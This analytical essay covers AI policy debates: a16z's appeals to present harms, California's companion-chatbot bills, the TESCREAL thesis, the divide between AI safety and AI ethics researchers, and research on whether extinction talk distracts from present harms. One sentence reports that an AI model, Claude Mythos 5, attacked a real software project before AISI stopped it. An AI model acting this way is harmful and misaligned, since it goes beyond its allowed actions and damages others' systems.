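A good test of an appeal to present harms is whether the speaker supports a rule on those harms when no bill on catastrophic risk is at stake, because the rule then can't be used as an argument against something else. California's bills on companion chatbots provided such a test, and the coalition opposed them. One refusal doesn't prove much, because a bill can be badly written, as AB 1064 arguably was. It would count in a16z's favour if the firm drafted the child protections in its roadmap as a bill and spent money to get it passed.

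Readers can also check whether the speaker asks for the same standard of evidence for present harms and future disasters. This is hard because the two kinds of risk produce different evidence. Hiring software makes millions of decisions that researchers can count. But a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has an even chance of not happening for 69 years, so a government that waits for it to happen will probably wait a long time and then be too late to prevent it. A fair standard would accept tests of the steps that lead to a disaster as evidence.

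The firm does better here than its critics might expect. It asks for evidence of marginal risk before Congress writes new laws about either present harms or catastrophes, and Casado applied this standard to election deepfakes. In the podcast he accepted that if someone developed an AI system that nobody could contain, "then you may have the conversation" about regulating development, but he added that nobody had shown anything like it. Six months later, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. AISI stopped the model quickly, so the incident doesn't meet his condition, but it is the kind of evidence he asked for.

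He asks for less evidence that regulation does harm. He said uncertainty about the rules "really is death" for start-ups, and his example was one investor who had withdrawn an offer to a company. He sees such cases first-hand and may well be right, but he would be unlikely to accept one rejected job applicant as proof that hiring software discriminates.

Anyone who asks for evidence should also want people to be able to collect it. Bommasani and colleagues could find unfair hiring models only because they had records of four million applications. The coalition has opposed bills that would make companies carry out audits and risk assessments, which produce that kind of information.

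The best sign that someone means an appeal to present harms is that they stand to lose something by making it. At SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation, a company that broke the rules once with each of 20,000 children could owe $20 million, so a company that supports such a law is taking a risk. The roadmap's parental controls and crisis procedures would cost the firm's own investments a little money. A professor who owns no shares risks no money by supporting a rule, so that support is weaker evidence of sincerity. Gebru, however, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over her paper on language models, which is good evidence that she meant it.

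Someone could pass every one of these checks and still be wrong about which harms matter most.

### Why Andreessen puts safety and ethics together

It is odd that Andreessen attacks AI safety and AI ethics as one campaign if they are different fields whose members seldom work together. *The Stories We Govern By* suggests a reason, based on a comparison of his manifesto with MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) and the research philosophy that Gebru's institute DAIR published in 2022. The study uses discourse analysis, which here means reading each text closely for its underlying assumptions. It examines the future each text describes, which social groups would win or lose in that future, how the text presents science and technology, and how much power it portrays people as having to change course.

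MIRI argues that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone unless governments act together to stop or strictly control its development. Andreessen argues that entrepreneurs and markets make everybody richer as long as officials stay out of the way. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities, whose members should help choose the research questions and be paid for taking part. It rejects MIRI's panic and Andreessen's triumphalism as distractions from real risks.

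The study concludes that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That is an odd use of the word. A doctor who says an untreated infection will kill a patient isn't a determinist, since she thinks treatment will work. It would be fairer to say each text leaves little room for anyone else's remedy. The comparison is also a little uneven, because DAIR was explaining how it does research, while Andreessen was writing a polemic. One text also can't represent a whole movement, and the study calls its result a snapshot.

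Rejecting both agendas brings out a view that MIRI and DAIR share, which is that not building a technology can be the right choice. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for dangerous AI development, and DAIR defends the right to refuse to build a harmful system even if engineers know how. They would refuse different things for different reasons. Andreessen's manifesto has no example of a technology that people should decline to build. Someone with that outlook may well see a philosopher who fears extinction and a sociologist who opposes police face recognition as the same sort of person.

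### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Émile Torres instead group AI safety with the people racing to build AI. They call this group TESCREAL, after seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope that technology will let people overcome the limits of human biology. Rationalism here means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky, and longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

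Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and ideas, and that their roots lie in twentieth-century eugenics, including its ranking of people by intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which largely accepts this thesis, explains that the movements promise a utopia if superhuman AI goes well and an apocalypse if it goes badly. Their members keep building it anyway, and the threat of apocalypse gives them a reason to get there first.

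This thesis has some support. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society, and several leading AI companies have close ties to people from these movements. Andreessen has described himself as a TESCREAList. The June essay's praise of intelligence also fits the thesis, though a person can admire intelligence without supporting eugenics.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report critics' objections that the label conflates distinct ideas and that preventing an AI disaster is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. Both objections seem right. Effective altruists and effective accelerationists disagree about whether to slow AI down, which is what a legislator most needs to know about them. The origin of an idea also doesn't show that it is false. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem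 the founders of e/acc borrowed, was a eugenicist, but he also developed much of modern significance testing, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination in hiring. The thesis works better as a history of some influential people than as an answer to the argument that a capable system with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous.

### Why safety and ethics researchers are not allies

Andreessen gave AI safety and AI ethics researchers a reason to join forces by opposing both fields, but many of them don't see it that way. If Gebru and Torres are right that accelerationists and AI safety researchers share intellectual roots, an ethics researcher has no reason to side with either group.

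Bristow and colleagues think much of the conflict comes from one factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. An ethics researcher who thinks the chance is negligible will see money spent on it as wasted, and may think the warnings promote AI companies by making their products sound powerful. A safety researcher who thinks the chance is considerable may see work on bias as trivial compared with that danger. An attack from a venture capitalist gives neither researcher a reason to change their estimate.

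Safety researchers and ethics researchers also tend to have different values. Safety researchers often want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers are more likely to start with the people who are worst off now. Those aims can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts, for example when a foundation has one grant to give.

Old insults also divide the two camps. In 2023, Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risks Gebru had described in the paper that led to her losing her job. He answered that a digital intelligence much smarter than people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Safety researchers resent critics who call their work a fetish or dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect".

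To measure how far apart published research on AI safety and AI ethics is, Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by main subject. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the papers and overtook ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the definitions. The model had to put each paper in a single class, and the ethics class was for research on harms to people and groups, so a safety paper that dwelt on such harms could easily be classed as ethics. But the growth of safety research helps explain why ethics researchers feel that another field is taking their place.

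According to Bristow and colleagues, the two sides support many of the same policy proposals, and both think that technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously. In 2025 civil rights organisations, child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups all opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. It threatened all of them, and they could oppose it without agreeing on what the states should do, but writing a law together would be much harder.

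### Whether extinction talk does distract

Andreessen shows that a person can complain about distraction without caring much about the harms that ethics researchers study, so it is reasonable to ask accelerationists which harms they mean. His example doesn't count against Gebru and her co-authors, who were asking for more regulation. They could be right that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms even if every investor who repeats the argument is insincere. Two essays and one firm's papers also don't represent all accelerationists.

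At least one good experiment has tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in 2025. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they worried more about the immediate harms throughout.

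The experiments measured the opinions of ordinary readers, but the ethics researchers were at least as concerned about funders, journalists and officials, whose time and money are more limited. Congress might offer better evidence. By early 2025 it had considered 158 bills mentioning AI in two years, according to a Brennan Center count in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), but had passed no comprehensive AI law. Bills on catastrophe may have taken some staff time from bills on present harms, but Congress didn't pass a law on catastrophe in their place.
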